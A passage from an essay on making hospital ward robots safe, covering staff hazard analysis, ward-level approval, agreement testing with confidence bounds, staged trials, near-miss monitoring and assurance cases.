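This limitation is not necessarily a mistake, because an inspector needs something to check, and an official definition of attentiveness would soon become another proxy. The danger is that a hospital will treat compliance as proof that a robot behaves as the nurses would want.

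### Narrowing the gap on a working ward

Hospitals can begin with a hazard analysis that includes ward staff. An engineer describes each task, and staff explain what could happen if the robot acted too early, too late, in the wrong place or not at all. Staff would soon mention the drip stand when asked about a robot that stops too late, and the resuscitation team when asked about one that does not move.

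There is reasonable evidence that this finds problems. Participants in *Towards Considerate Embodied AI* saw a robot in a tidy laboratory and quickly asked about wet showers, which the demonstration had not included. The Singapore nurse stepped in front of Florence and found that it tended to tip. But neither study followed wards to see whether such discoveries reduced injuries.

Staff will sometimes disagree about what the robot should do. Burton and colleagues suggest reflective equilibrium, a method from philosophy in which people compare their judgements about particular cases with their general principles and revise either until the two are consistent. A team might start with the principle that everyone should give way equally, decide that this is wrong for a patient with a drip stand, and replace it with a rule that the robot gives way to anyone with equipment or a walking aid. Burton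 and colleagues describe their approaches as largely aspirational and do not test whether this one produces safer robots.

The settings this process produces need approval for each ward. The clearest evidence is still the delivery robot that Mutlu and Forlizzi studied, which fitted in on the postpartum units but not on the medical ones. A ward manager should approve the speed, the clearance and the rule for emergencies, and review them when the ward changes, because a setting that suits a corridor in the morning may be dangerous once trolleys fill it.

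Agreement tests like the one proposed for the distress score could also check the "all clear". The most important figure would be how many patients the robot cleared but nurses would not have. Even if a robot missed none of the 60 deteriorating patients in a small test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%, because the upper 95% confidence limit after no failures is roughly three divided by the number of cases. Florence's trial, which used videos, a patient survey and discussions with nurses, did not measure this kind of agreement.

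A staged trial limits the harm while staff learn what the robot does. In Finland, nurses practised with Välkky on a ward that had beds, drip stands and wheelchairs but no patients, as well as on a working neurological ward. *Välkky's voyage on to a hospital ward* shows that this gave nurses and roboticists time to find and discuss problems, though the study had only one robot and a few nurses and could not show that risk fell. Each stage should include people the previous stage left out. After Florence's success with patients who had no impairments, the next step would be a supervised trial with patients who have them, rather than use across the whole ward.

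After that, the hospital has to keep monitoring the robots. Counting injuries is not enough because they are rare. If a robot completes 10,000 trips without injuring anyone, the true rate could still be as high as three in 10,000. At that rate, a hospital whose robots make 100 trips a day would expect about 11 injuries a year. Near misses, manual overrides and robots that staff have parked give an earlier warning. Burton and colleagues also propose using operational data to check whether the original safety assumptions still hold. They cite some encouraging initial work, but it concerns treating an irregular heartbeat after chest surgery, which is very different from operating a robot on a ward.

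An assurance case brings these findings together in a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues argue that established safety methods still work for autonomous systems but need additions where machine learning handles perception or decisions. *What's my role?* recommends setting out each person's responsibilities early, so that the nearest operator does not bear all the liability, a problem Elish calls the "moral crumple zone".

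For the drip stand, the hospital might claim that the robot can share one corridor with slow-moving patients during the day. It could support this with the width of the corridor, tests in which staff push drip stands towards the robot, and three months of near-miss reports. The case would also identify the manager who can suspend the robot and include the assumption that at least 1.8 metres of the corridor stays clear. If porters begin to leave trolleys there, the argument no longer holds, even though the robot hasn't changed.

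Safety engineers have long experience with assurance cases, and the main safety standard for cars requires one. But no trial has shown that hospitals with assurance cases for their robots have fewer injuries than those without. People can also write an assurance case just to justify a robot they have already bought. A nurse who was not involved in the purchase could test the case by asking which patients were missing from the evidence.
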